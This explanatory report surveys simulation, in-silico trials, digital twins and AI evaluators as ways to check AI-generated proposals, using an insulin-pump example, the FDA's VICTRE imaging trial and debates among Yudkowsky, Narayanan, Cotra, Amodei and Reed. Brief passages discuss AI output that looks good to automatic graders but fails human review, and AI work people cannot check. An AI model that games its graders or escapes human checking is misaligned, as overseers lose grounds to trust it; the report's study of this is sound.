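# Simulation and AI-run virtual testing as a way to keep validation at machine speed

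## What virtual testing is and why the speed of checking matters

Virtual testing means trying a design, a program or a treatment on a computer model before trying it in the real world. Aircraft engineers have worked this way for decades, and makers of medical devices now do the same with simulated patients. The practice matters more now that AI systems produce molecules, treatment plans and robot behaviors faster than anyone can try them. In this report, the generator is the AI system that makes a proposal, and the tester is whatever judges the proposal before use. A tester may be a person, a computer model, another AI system, a laboratory experiment or a trial on patients.

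### Try it, watch it, undo it

People often have to decide on an AI's proposal without being able to follow the reasoning behind it. The usual solution is to try the proposal on a small scale, watch what happens, and undo it if it goes wrong, which doesn't require understanding why it works. But this approach depends on failures appearing while the trial is still small, someone being able to reverse the damage, and trials finishing about as fast as new proposals arrive.

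Software comes closest to meeting these conditions. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a tool that returns a software agent to an earlier state with a note of what went wrong. For robots and other machines, the nearest equivalent is probably the runtime monitor, which *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes as a mechanism that hands control to a fallback when the system nears a violation. Mistakes are harder to undo in medicine. For example, a dose of insulin keeps acting for hours, and a doctor can counter an overdose but can't remove the insulin already given.

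Speed is a problem even when a test's effects are easy to undo. In the Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that the cost of producing another hypothesis is approaching zero, while the cost of testing it physically is not. Automated ideas would then "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench". *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) gives rough durations for a new drug: days to weeks to synthesize it, weeks to months for toxicity tests, years for clinical trials and decades for long-term observation. Running more tests in parallel only partly helps, because the next hypothesis worth testing often depends on the last result.

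How hard it is to check a result depends on the field. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, puts mathematics at the easy end because a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs line by line) can rule out false proofs mechanically. Candidate molecules need laboratory work or simulation, and both sometimes pass a bad candidate or reject a good one. Some scientific hypotheses need years of experiments, or instruments that do not exist yet.

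### A running example: the insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin and have to supply it themselves. A closed-loop pump automates part of this. A sensor under the skin reports glucose every few minutes, and a program called the controller decides how much insulin to deliver. If an AI proposed twenty new controllers a day, and each needed six months of patient data before doctors would trust it, more than 3,600 other controllers would be waiting when the first result came in.

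The number twenty is made up, but six months is a realistic length for such a study. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, a paper on testing insulin decisions by computer, cites a six-month randomized trial in which pump users had their settings adjusted every two weeks.

AI systems already do something close to the generator's half of the example. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, Sarkar (2026) trained language models to run an insulin pump and reported that simulated patients spent 73.5% of the time in the target glucose range. *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose models direct control of a simulated pump in 212 tasks, each lasting 72 simulated hours. It scored the results on a 100-point index that gives 50% of the weight to time in range, 35% to avoiding low glucose and 15% to steadiness. On this index, Claude Opus 5.5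 scored 73.5 and OpenAPS, an open-source controller, scored 71.2. The other four models scored below OpenAPS.

Virtual testing is attractive because one pass through those tasks covers 636 days of patient time. Failures also harm no one. In one task, the tube feeding insulin into a simulated teenager kept leaking. The model found the leak once and replaced the infusion set, but failed to recognize the leak when it returned and kept ordering more insulin. Her glucose was in range about 11% of the time, compared with 45% under OpenAPS. The researchers could then review every dose. They also say that the gap between their simulator and a real body limits what the scores mean for patients.

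### The kinds of virtual tester

A **simulator** is a computer model that predicts how a proposal would behave in the world. Sarkar used one from the universities of Virginia and Padova. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes how it works. The model divides the body into compartments such as stomach, gut, blood and tissue, with an equation for what flows in and out of each. Blood glucose, for example, rises as the liver makes glucose and the gut absorbs it. It falls as the brain and red blood cells burn glucose, the kidneys excrete it and some passes into other tissue. A virtual patient is a list of numbers that sets the rates in these equations.

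Changing the list gives another simulated patient, which makes it possible to test a drug or device on many such patients in an **in-silico trial**. In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, slides for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Pathmanathan (2024) describes this as simulating a device on a "virtual cohort". The 2008 version of the diabetes simulator came with 100 simulated adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

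Some simulators are too slow to run on every candidate. A **surrogate model** is a fast learned approximation of such a simulator, which can be made by training a machine-learning model on the simulator's results. It inherits the simulator's errors and adds its own. Glucose models are small enough that a surrogate's extra speed hardly matters, but for simulations of air flowing over a wing, it can determine whether a search is feasible.

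Someone has to write the equations for a simulator like the diabetes one. A **world model** is a simulator learned from data, which predicts what a camera or other sensor will show after each action. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the use of world models to test robot policies, the programs that choose a robot's next movement. The motivation is that real trials take a lot of human time, and the paper cites an earlier project that needed 100 human hours for 2,500 robot trials. In the virtual version, the policy receives a starting image and picks an action, and the world model generates the video that should follow. The policy then picks its next action based on that video, and so on until the task ends. A person, or an AI model that can interpret video, then judges whether the robot succeeded.

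Ma and colleagues also describe how to evaluate such a tester by measuring several policies' success rates on real robots and inside the world model, then computing the correlation between the two sets of rates. This correlation is the tester's **predictive validity**. The world models that judged policies best were those that followed the robot's actions accurately over long stretches, and these did not always produce the most realistic images. In testing, **fidelity** means how closely a simulator's predictions match reality for the question asked.

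**Digital twin** is the most loosely used of these terms. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (US National Academies, 2024) defines it as a virtual copy of a system, which may be a machine, a living thing or a group of people. The copy has to reproduce how the system is built, what surrounds it and how it behaves. Data from the physical counterpart must keep updating the twin, and the twin must be able to predict and must inform decisions that have some value. Information therefore has to flow both ways between the object and the model. A model of one particular jet engine, corrected after each flight and used to schedule its maintenance, is a digital twin, but a simulator of jet engines in general is not. The six-month diabetes trial used similar twins. According to *From narratives to numbers and back*, a review of diabetes research methods, participants could replay their own glucose history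 through their twins and see what a change of pump settings would have done.

An **AI evaluator** is an AI model that scores or inspects another model's output. It may watch a simulation, as in the robot study, or read the proposal without one. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of AI operators for chemical plants, places different kinds of checks just before a command goes to a simulated plant. In one arrangement a second language model reviews the command, in another a digital twin predicts its effects, and in others fixed rules decide whether to let it through. AI evaluators are quick and can review almost any kind of proposal, but they have known weaknesses. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI in the research process, reports that automated peer reviews can read coherently and still miss decisive flaws in method or give inflated scores.

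In the pump example, the generator proposes a batch of controllers. An AI evaluator might read the code and reject the obviously defective ones, and then an in-silico trial runs the rest on virtual patients. The few that do well go to a physical trial, and a controller that passes goes into use, where someone still monitors it. Measurements from the physical trial and from daily use are then used to correct the simulator. World models and surrogates are used at the same stage as the simulator. A digital twin usually comes later because it needs a particular person or machine to copy, though if a patient already has a twin, developers can use it to test a controller the patient has never worn.

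### Verification, validation and context of use

**Verification** checks that someone built a model or product as specified, which for a simulator means that the code solves its equations correctly. **Validation** checks that the model or product fits the real world and the need it is meant to serve. The 2008 diabetes simulator could have solved its equations correctly and still simulated low glucose poorly. Dalla Man and colleagues explain that insulin paradoxically acts more strongly below a certain glucose level, and that the original equations could not describe this range well. The 2013 version added the missing effect. To validate the simulator, Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014), in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*, compared simulated glucose with the records of a clinical trial.

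Proposals have the same gap. *OperAItor* points out that a command can address a real controller, stay within its permitted range and still push the plant towards an emergency shutdown. Validating a digital twin is never quite finished, because the engine or patient it models wears or ages, and a twin that matched last year may not match now.

A simulator is valid only for its **context of use**, which is the specific question and range of conditions for which people may trust its answer. The FDA's 2023 guidance builds its credibility rules for medical devices around this idea. The question should be narrow and concern the real world. In Pathmanathan's slides, "Is the device safe?" is too broad, while asking whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load is about right.

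According to Dalla Man and colleagues, the FDA accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions of the diabetes simulator for a single meal only. A user can enter three meals a day, but the results would not be realistic because these versions hold the patient's parameters constant, while a real person's vary from meal to meal. Sarkar calls the simulator FDA-approved, and Li and colleagues describe Sarkar's tests as 24-hour simulations. Whether the approval covers a whole day depends on the version, so calling the simulator FDA-approved is not enough to establish that it does.

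### Finding something that works and having grounds to trust it

People run tests for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is discovery, which means helping the generator find something that works, and the other is assurance, which means giving people grounds to rely on what it found.

For discovery, a tester can be fairly crude. If the simulator passes a bad controller, the next stage will probably catch it, and only a place in a trial is wasted. If it rejects a good one, an idea is lost, but the generator will produce more. Dalla Man and colleagues credit simulation with this kind of screening, which rules out ineffective ways of controlling glucose at low cost. For assurance, passing a bad controller is more serious, because a controller that passes the last test is used on a patient. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar distinction for laboratory work, noting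 that computer checks can weed out impossible schedules and unsafe steps but cannot establish that the experiment will work. A simulator's score is also weaker evidence once a generator has tuned its controllers against it, since some of the gain may come from quirks of the simulator.

The diabetes simulator falls somewhere between the two purposes, because its results gave enough assurance to begin testing on people but not to replace that testing. Cobelli (2022), one of its developers, dates the FDA's acceptance of it to January 18, 2008. Simulation replaced animal trials in the sequence from concept to product, but clinical trials were still required. The first approval of a human trial based on in-silico testing alone came that April.

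The human trial provides an **anchor**, meaning evidence that does not depend on the generator or the tester. Physical measurements and machine-checked proofs are two kinds of anchor.

### Where opinions divide

Some researchers and companies expect virtual tests to replace most physical ones. Others doubt this, either because they think slow experiments will still limit the pace or because they think people will be left with results they cannot check. A middle position is to use simulation to get more information from a small number of real tests. The disagreement is about four questions: whether a simulator stays accurate for designs unlike those it was built on; whether the generator and tester have **correlated error**, meaning they are wrong on the same cases more often than they would be by chance; whether AI can check AI without circular reasoning; and how much of the total delay virtual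 testing removes when the remaining physical stages are no faster.

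## The view that virtual tests can replace most physical ones

The optimistic view is that people run most physical tests because they lack the time, data or computing power to get the answer another way, and that AI is removing those limits. Few people expect simulation to end physical testing. The case for replacing most of it rests partly on an argument about how much a very capable AI could work out without experiments, and partly on examples of regulators and manufacturers already accepting a computer model's result in place of a physical test.

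### Thinking in place of experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, set out the argument in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin by granting part of the objection. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, and two of those go on riding a horse to the store and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the store remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people would still have to wait for cells to grow. But Yudkowsky and Soares think the comparison is too gloomy, because better thinking can also reduce the waiting. They suggest that an AI could:

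- study existing data harder and find that they already contain the answer;
- find a different test that is just as reliable but faster;
- run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel and combine the results;
- run several complicated tests at once and accept data that are hard to untangle;
- build equipment that speeds up the experiment, such as a single bacterium that makes every drug of interest, so that the laboratory has one order to fill instead of many;
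- take its ten best guesses about how the world works and build a device that functions under all of them, with no test at all.

Most of these are ways to run physical experiments better. Only reusing old data and designing for every possibility avoid the experiment altogether. The parallel tests could be virtual. If a quick test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 such tests is right about 98% of the time, but only if their errors are independent. If a simulator leaves out the same effect every time, 25 runs provide little more evidence than one.

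Their example of people removing a bottleneck is the Human Genome Project. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment. This is good evidence that a slow stage can speed up once people work on it. But the improvement was in reading real DNA, so it supports the case for faster physical experiments more than the case for virtual ones.

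The main example of relying on old data is Einstein's theory of general relativity. In 1919 Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse and found that the sun bent their light as the theory predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait for this, because the theory already explained a feature of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. Scientists gave the Mercury evidence less weight because the data came before the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares regard discounting old data in this way as a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and cheating, which a better reasoner could do without.

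Mercury's orbit is an unusually favorable example for the argument. General relativity has no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to fit the orbit, so the match was strong evidence for the theory. Models of the body have many adjustable numbers; *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, a review of glucose-sensor algorithms, counts 36 for each virtual patient in the Virginia and Padova diabetes simulator. A model with that many can match old data and still predict new cases badly.

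Yudkowsky and Soares argue about what an AI could discover, and they do not recommend virtual testing as a safeguard. They accept that the need for data may slow an AI down, and claim only that this limit is weaker than it looks. If an AI skips an experiment because it is already sure of the answer, a doctor deciding whether to use its insulin controller has no more reason to trust it than before.

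### What carries over from virtual practice

Forethought, a research group that studies how fast AI could transform the economy, argues that AI training methods generalize well even though the trained networks generalize badly. It makes this argument in an article on whether data shortages will slow AI progress, in response to the common objection that whatever an AI learns in a simulator will stop working outside it. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but AlphaZero used one learning algorithm to master both games. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for text and later used it for images, sound and the control of agents. Forethought also gives the example of human learning ability, which evolved for hunting on the savanna but also lets people understand string theory.

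Forethought concludes from this that AI systems could develop a far more efficient learning algorithm entirely inside a data center, using virtual tasks, and then apply it to real jobs. The algorithm would need no more examples of each job than a person does, and companies could gather those in a few months. It would also have some real tasks to practice on along the way, so it could correct itself.

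In the pump example, a controller that is a network trained on virtual patients may fail on real patients. A method of learning how to dose could transfer better if it then had real patients' data to learn from. The argument therefore implies that less physical data is needed, and at a later stage, but some is still necessary. Each controller the method produces is also a new trained network, which someone has to check. The article is about how quickly AI could learn, and does not propose virtual tests as a way to check the AI's work.

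The chess example is also weaker than it seems. A computer reproduces the rules of chess and Go exactly, so moving from one game to the other does not involve moving from a simulation to the real world. The transformer is a better example, because images and sound come from the real world. AI research may be the best case for the view, because trying a new training method in a data center is a real test. As Forethought points out, a company that wants its AI to do AI research has full access to the setting in which the AI will work.

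Another argument is that accurate simulation requires only better software and more computing power, not new knowledge of nature. The laws that govern molecules and materials under ordinary conditions are well understood. People still run experiments on molecules and materials largely because nobody has written software that applies those laws accurately to large, complicated systems, and because the computing would cost too much. Capable AI could write better software, and data centers keep adding computing power.

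More computing power alone won't be enough. An exact quantum description of n interacting two-state particles takes 2ⁿ numbers, or about a million billion for fifty particles. Chemists therefore use approximations, many of which work well. Supporters add that a designer can avoid whatever is hard to predict and leave a margin for error. If a simulation may misjudge a bracket's strength by 5%, an engineer can make the bracket 10% stronger than necessary.

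This reply works better for brackets than for insulin. Too much insulin and too little are both dangerous, so increasing the safety margin against one reduces the margin against the other. Researchers also based the form of the glucose equations on physiology, rather than deriving it directly from basic physics, and took the numbers from measurements on people. A faster computer would therefore solve the same equations sooner without making them more accurate.

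### A breast-imaging trial on virtual patients

The most complete comparison between a virtual trial and a human one concerns breast X-rays. Digital mammography takes a flat picture, while digital breast tomosynthesis takes a series of pictures from different angles that software combines into slices. Siemens sought FDA approval to use tomosynthesis in place of mammography on one of its machines, using evidence from a human trial that ran from 2012 to 2016. Each of the 326 women in the trial, from seven clinical sites, had both kinds of X-ray, and 31 radiologists read the images.

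FDA scientists then repeated the comparison on computers in a project called VICTRE, the Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation. *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. One program generated 3,000 virtual breasts by arranging fat, glands, ducts, blood vessels and ligaments at random within a breast-shaped volume. Another compressed each breast as the real machine would. The researchers then inserted lesions, either 5-millimeter masses with spiky edges or clusters of tiny calcium deposits, into about two thirds of the breasts. A third program traced X-rays through the tissue to a detector modeled on the Siemens device. Computing errors removed 14 virtual patients, which left 2,986. Thirty statistical programs took the place of radiologists and scored small regions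 of the images for signs of a lesion.

Both trials measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a reader gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a lesion than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1.

| | Human trial | VICTRE |
|---|---|---|
| AUC with mammography | 0.818 | 0.901 |
| AUC with tomosynthesis | 0.861 | 0.960 |
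| Gain from tomosynthesis, all lesions | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| Gain for masses | 0.065 | 0.090 |
| Gain for calcium deposits | −0.047 | 0.027 |

Tomosynthesis performed better in both trials, by similar amounts. Badano and colleagues conclude that the virtual trial would have led to a regulatory assessment similar to the real trial's.

For calcium deposits, the virtual trial favored tomosynthesis and the human trial favored mammography. The human estimate was too imprecise, with a standard error of 0.032, to establish that tomosynthesis is worse at finding them. But the two estimates are about 2.3 standard errors apart, which is more than chance usually produces. Badano and colleagues suggest that small deposits may look sharper in the simulation than in real images because virtual patients keep perfectly still, and that the human trial may differ because it counted any lesion with some calcium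 in it. They still write that tomosynthesis "undoubtedly outperforms" mammography on these deposits, which seems too confident because a simulation without movement could produce this advantage.

The main run took about two weeks of computing. The whole project took 1.75 years, compared with about four for the human trial, and used an estimated one third of the resources, though staff time was similar. Most of the 1.75 years evidently went into building and checking the models. A second trial on a similar machine might go faster, but the researchers warn that other imaging systems would need their own adaptations.

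Several things helped VICTRE succeed. Physicists understand very well how X-rays pass through matter. The question was also narrow. According to *In silico imaging clinical trials*, a later account of the project, the programs that read the images were given the shape and position of each possible lesion, whereas a radiologist has to search for it. The researchers also had earlier human data, and they adjusted the lesions until mammography performed about as well as in published studies. They did this without looking at the tomosynthesis results, which makes the comparison between the two methods fairer.

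VICTRE did not replace the human trial, because the FDA's decision was based on the human results. Badano and colleagues say that virtual trials should complement traditional trials and keep the traditional ones small. Doctors also want to know more about a screening method than whether it finds lesions. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan et al., 2024) notes that a trial with more than 100,000 patients is still comparing the two technologies.

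### The diabetes simulator and animal tests

The FDA has accepted the Virginia and Padova diabetes simulator in place of animal tests since 2008. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, a review of the technology, states that nobody has run animal experiments to design insulin-pump controllers since then.

Virtual testing is much faster than physical testing. *Diabetes Technology*, an earlier review, reports that the simulator covers 24 hours of automated insulin delivery in under two seconds. At that speed, testing the twenty controllers from the pump example on all 300 virtual patients for six months each would take one processor about 25 days, or thirty processors less than a day. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the simulator's developers that six controllers that started out in simulation have advanced to clinical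 practice, two of them with clearance in both the United States and Europe.

The FDA's acceptance also covers more than pumps. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*, a simulation study of two long-acting insulins, lists modified insulins and glucose sensors among the products whose preclinical tests the simulator can replace. Each extension depended on new human data. For example, the 2017 version added changes over the day that earlier versions left out. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a 2026 review, that version's developers calibrated it with meal tests that used three chemical tracers to follow glucose through the body.

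The simulator still leaves out some ordinary situations. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, a study of insulin dosing during exercise, points out that it does not model physical activity, which can lower glucose sharply. Resalat and colleagues (2019), in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, built a separate simulator that includes exercise, using data from 20 patients. They also explain that the 2008 version of the original simulator showed too little low glucose. This error is dangerous because it makes a controller that gives too much insulin look safer than it is. The human trials that followed could still expose the problem.

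The simulator had several advantages over most models of disease. Researchers can measure sugar and insulin in the blood and follow them with tracers, so they know the main flows reasonably well. The simulator also only had to decide which controllers were fit to try on people, and to do that better than animal tests, which is a much lower standard than matching a clinical trial. Even so, *Diabetes Technology* warns that a controller that performs well in simulation is not guaranteed to perform well in patients.

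### Drugs for the heart and liver

Virtual tests have been more accurate than animal tests in at least one area of drug safety. Some drugs block the channels that carry charged particles in and out of heart cells, which can cause a dangerous irregular heartbeat. Balmus and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Passini and colleagues, who built 1,213 virtual heart cells with different channel strengths and simulated the effects of 62 drugs. The simulations predicted which drugs carry the risk with 89% accuracy, compared with 75% for experiments on rabbit hearts. The FDA supports CiPA, an initiative that promotes this kind of model. As with X-rays, researchers understand the mechanism well, and they had clinical records of the drugs' risks to check against.

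The same review describes a liver model used to test a family of migraine drugs on 285 virtual patients. The model predicted liver damage from telcagepant, which its maker had already abandoned for that reason, and lower risk from four newer drugs. Clinical trials later supported the prediction about the newer drugs, which is stronger evidence for the model than the telcagepant result, which was already known.

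Predicting whether a drug will save lives over several years is more ambitious. A project called SIRIUS simulated 204,691 patients with diseased arteries and predicted that inclisiran, a cholesterol drug, would reduce major cardiovascular events by 25.2% over five years compared with placebo. The prediction came before the results of the five-year trials, which will show how accurate it was. For the optimistic view to hold across medicine, virtual patients would have to replace trials like these, because they take the longest. But no approval depends on the SIRIUS result, since doctors could already prescribe inclisiran to lower cholesterol.

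### A factory model in Poland

Manufacturers can often drop their own tests without asking a regulator. Evertiq's *Digital twins in the automotive industry* (2026) describes how ZF, which makes parts for commercial vehicles, uses what it calls a digital twin at its plant in Wrocław. Krzysztof Hyzopski, who leads the simulation group there, provided the account, which includes no figures for the model's accuracy.

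ZF uses the model mainly in final product testing. Engineers built it from hundreds of combinations of critical measurements, including some outside the permitted range. When a supplier delivers a part that misses its specification, engineers can use the model to predict whether the finished product will still work, instead of sending the part for analysis or returning it. They also test a changed component in the model before stopping the production line to introduce it.

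According to Hyzopski, replacing a vibration test with a virtual one saves days or weeks, and replacing a durability test saves months. The savings are largest when the equipment is busy. A test bench may have no free slot for six months, so skipping one test can save far more time than the test would take.

The conditions resemble those in the medical cases. ZF knows how its products work, has measured many of them, and asks only whether a particular deviation matters. Hyzopski stresses that the model took a lot of work, because it has to account for everything the physical test would check. He also says that ZF must confirm the model's results "in reality", which suggests that the company has moved some of its physical testing to the model-building stage. He thinks the bigger change would be for European regulators to accept virtual tests when they approve vehicles, which they are working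 on. He expects the wider shift to take several years, perhaps a dozen or more.

Drug factories have begun to use similar models. Foster reports in *How modeling and simulation are reshaping regulatory science* that since 2019 the FDA has created digital twins of continuous production lines for several tablet or capsule drugs.

### What regulators now accept

American law no longer requires animal tests before a drug's first trial in people. Congress made clear in 2022 that developers may use other methods, including computer models. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to move away from animal tests, beginning with monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made proteins that bind to a chosen target). FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) reports that the agency has ended six-month primate studies that it considered unnecessary for these antibodies. It has also expanded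 the use of combined evidence that can replace cancer studies involving more than 1,000 animals per product. *FDA Releases Retrospective Report on Roadmap to Reduce Animal Testing* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the agency also made permanent a program for assessing new kinds of test and set up a database of methods it has accepted.

The FDA's reasons are partly scientific. In a March 2026 press release, Commissioner Marty Makary said that animal testing has "a poor track record of predicting safety and efficacy in humans". The agency's web page *New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)* states that over 90% of drugs that are safe in animals fail in people. That figure combines drugs that harmed people with drugs that were safe but did not work, and it does not show how computer models would have done on the same drugs.

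FDA's draft guidance from the same month, *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026), asks developers to define a new method's context of use, show that it is relevant to human biology, document how reliably it performs and explain how it helps the agency reach a decision. Where an established test exists, developers should provide data showing that the new one identifies risks at least as well. The guidance is not binding, and a method that has not been fully validated can still contribute evidence on a specific concern. The move away from animal testing is only partly a move to virtual testing, because the guidance also covers cell cultures and miniature organs on chips, and its examples of accepted replacements include laboratory tests on reconstructed human skin.

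In July 2026 the House of Representatives passed the *FDA Modernization Act 3.0*. The bill would make the FDA replace references to "animal" tests in certain drug regulations with "nonclinical" tests, meaning tests not done on people. In September the FDA issued its own rule updating the terminology. The rule recognizes computer models as one kind of nonclinical test, but the FDA says the rule requires no particular method and does not change the standard of evidence. Drugs that pass these tests still go on to human trials. Experts quoted in Fierce Biotech's *FDA celebrates progress to end animal testing* (2026) warned that there is a long way to go even in replacing animal tests.

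According to Balmus and colleagues, developers in Europe have been able to ask the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for advice on new methods, including simulation, since 2008 or 2009. The main recent change is ICH M15, an international guideline adopted in January 2026 that makes modeling and simulation a standard part of drug applications to the EMA, the FDA and other member agencies. Developers have to state the question they are using the model to answer, the context of use, how much the decision depends on the model and what would happen if the decision were wrong. The greater the risk, the more evidence they need that the model is right, a principle that began with V&V 40, an engineering standard for medical devices.

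Another factor in the guideline is how far a proposal departs from what regulators normally expect. Balmus and colleagues point out that using virtual patients to answer a question that would usually take a clinical trial is by definition a large departure. Riskier uses may also need checking against independent data. Neither the EMA nor the FDA yet has a dedicated route for approving drugs based on virtual patients. Developers have barely begun to apply the new rules to models that link cells, tissues and whole organs.

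## The views that they cannot: slow experiments and results people cannot check

People who doubt that virtual tests can replace most physical ones have two separate reasons. The first is that developers have to wait for results from the real world, and better software may not shorten the wait much. The second is that a virtual test may produce a result in seconds that people still have no good reason to trust. Someone can hold only one of these doubts. Yudkowsky, for example, expects a very capable AI to need few experiments but thinks people would be unable to check its work.

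### Learning from real use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI methods are improving quickly but expect useful products to follow slowly, because developers have to learn from failures in real use. They contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any person after a few hours of playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and data from those drives improved the software. But this took over two decades, because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last.

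Narayanan and Kapoor apply this argument to uses of AI that are hard to simulate and in which errors are costly, so a good enough simulator would weaken it. They expect the problem to be common, partly because organizations rely on much unwritten knowledge. The loop of use and correction may then have to run separately in each industry, or even each organization, and privacy rules can stop the lessons from spreading. New scientific knowledge often requires experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policies. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow AI developers to scale up such experiments rapidly.

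They also argue that evidence of safety comes from use. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so its predictions on old records were based partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

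A careful reviewer could have found this mistake without a hospital trial, so it is weaker evidence for a speed limit than it first appears. The essay's two chatbot examples have the same weakness. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved strangely in long conversations, which its developers evidently hadn't expected people to have. Google seemingly never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Both tests would have been easy to run on a computer, but apparently nobody thought of them. Real users exposed the faults by doing things the developers hadn't planned for, whereas a faster simulator would only have run the planned cases sooner.

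In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation, Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, discussed what would change his mind. Cotra asked about systems that train mostly on games, code and simulated tasks but can also handle messy real ones. Narayanan agreed that such systems would be evidence against a speed limit on AI progress, as would "truly convincing simulations".

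He didn't define "convincing" and said his thesis is too broad for a yes-or-no forecast. A stricter version might require a simulator to predict physical results for designs its builders had never measured. The FDA's breast-imaging project partly meets that standard, though only for one narrow question.

Cotra also suggested testing whether more computing power could make an agent reliable. A small team might build an agent that plans a wedding dependably but is too slow and expensive to sell because it checks everything three times. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", since he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. At the time, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing alone could make an agent that reliable.

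Cotra mainly objects that a speed limit on the whole economy may not matter much. Medicine and law may adopt AI slowly, but she is more concerned about where the first explosive effects will occur, and harmful uses don't need regulators' approval. She worries that AI companies could develop a general, fast-learning system almost entirely through simulated tasks and their own internal work. The rest of the world would then have little experience of the system when it arrived. Simulation would have let the companies avoid the speed limit without giving outsiders any evidence that the system was safe.

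### What more intelligence cannot hurry

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects much faster progress than Narayanan does, but he also thinks the physical world will slow AI down. He argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that once AI makes intelligence plentiful, other factors will limit progress, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from extra pilots. He lists five of these factors. The table's last column, which is not from his essay, shows what a simulator could do about each.

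| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | What a simulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to follow one another | Skip an experiment, if researchers already understand the mechanism well enough to model it |
| Need for data | Physicists have many theories and too little particle-accelerator data to choose between them | Very little, since a simulator built on a theory can only return that theory's predictions |
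| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies in orbit, very far ahead | Very little, because small measurement errors soon ruin the forecast |
| Constraints from people | The law requires clinical trials | Shorten the trials, if regulators accept the results |
| Physical laws | Computing takes a minimum amount of energy for each bit erased | Nothing, and this also limits the simulator |

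Amodei thinks several of these limits are firm only in the short run. For example, AI could find ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, build instruments that collect new data, or improve the science so that human trials become cheaper or less necessary. He expects the limits to hold AI back heavily at first and then less as it finds ways around them, though never completely.

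His evidence comes from the history of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually of a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks having many more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more. Scientists have known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. That delay came mainly from the lack of an idea, not from waiting for experiments.

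This is a good reason to expect faster discovery, but a weaker one to expect faster assurance. If doctors worry that a treatment will cause harm after ten years, coming up with the treatment sooner doesn't help them find out whether it will. Amodei also expects AI to design and direct real experiments, so his optimism doesn't depend on simulations replacing them.

Other people think Amodei concedes too much. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions how anyone could be confident that there is no way around most of these bottlenecks, since AI could put many times more thought into each one than civilization has so far spent on any topic. That is a fair point about what AI may eventually discover, but a company that wants to skip a trial has to show that its own substitute works, and the possibility that some substitute exists isn't evidence of that.

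### Problems that only the world supplies

Reed (2026) makes a stronger claim in *The Goodhart Singularity*, one he warns is "bombastic". He argues that AI systems become good at what they practice, and that for most work the material to practice on doesn't exist. Programmers have left a huge record of code on the internet, while other professions have mostly left descriptions and advice. A language model may write convincing strategy tips for the tabletop game Dominion, but it learned to produce advice that looks good, which is a different skill from winning. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

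Reed doesn't think simulation can supply the missing practice, partly because an AI company needs some real results to tell whether simulated practice is working. He notes that even in coding, the field he considers most favorable to AI, human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of programming ability.

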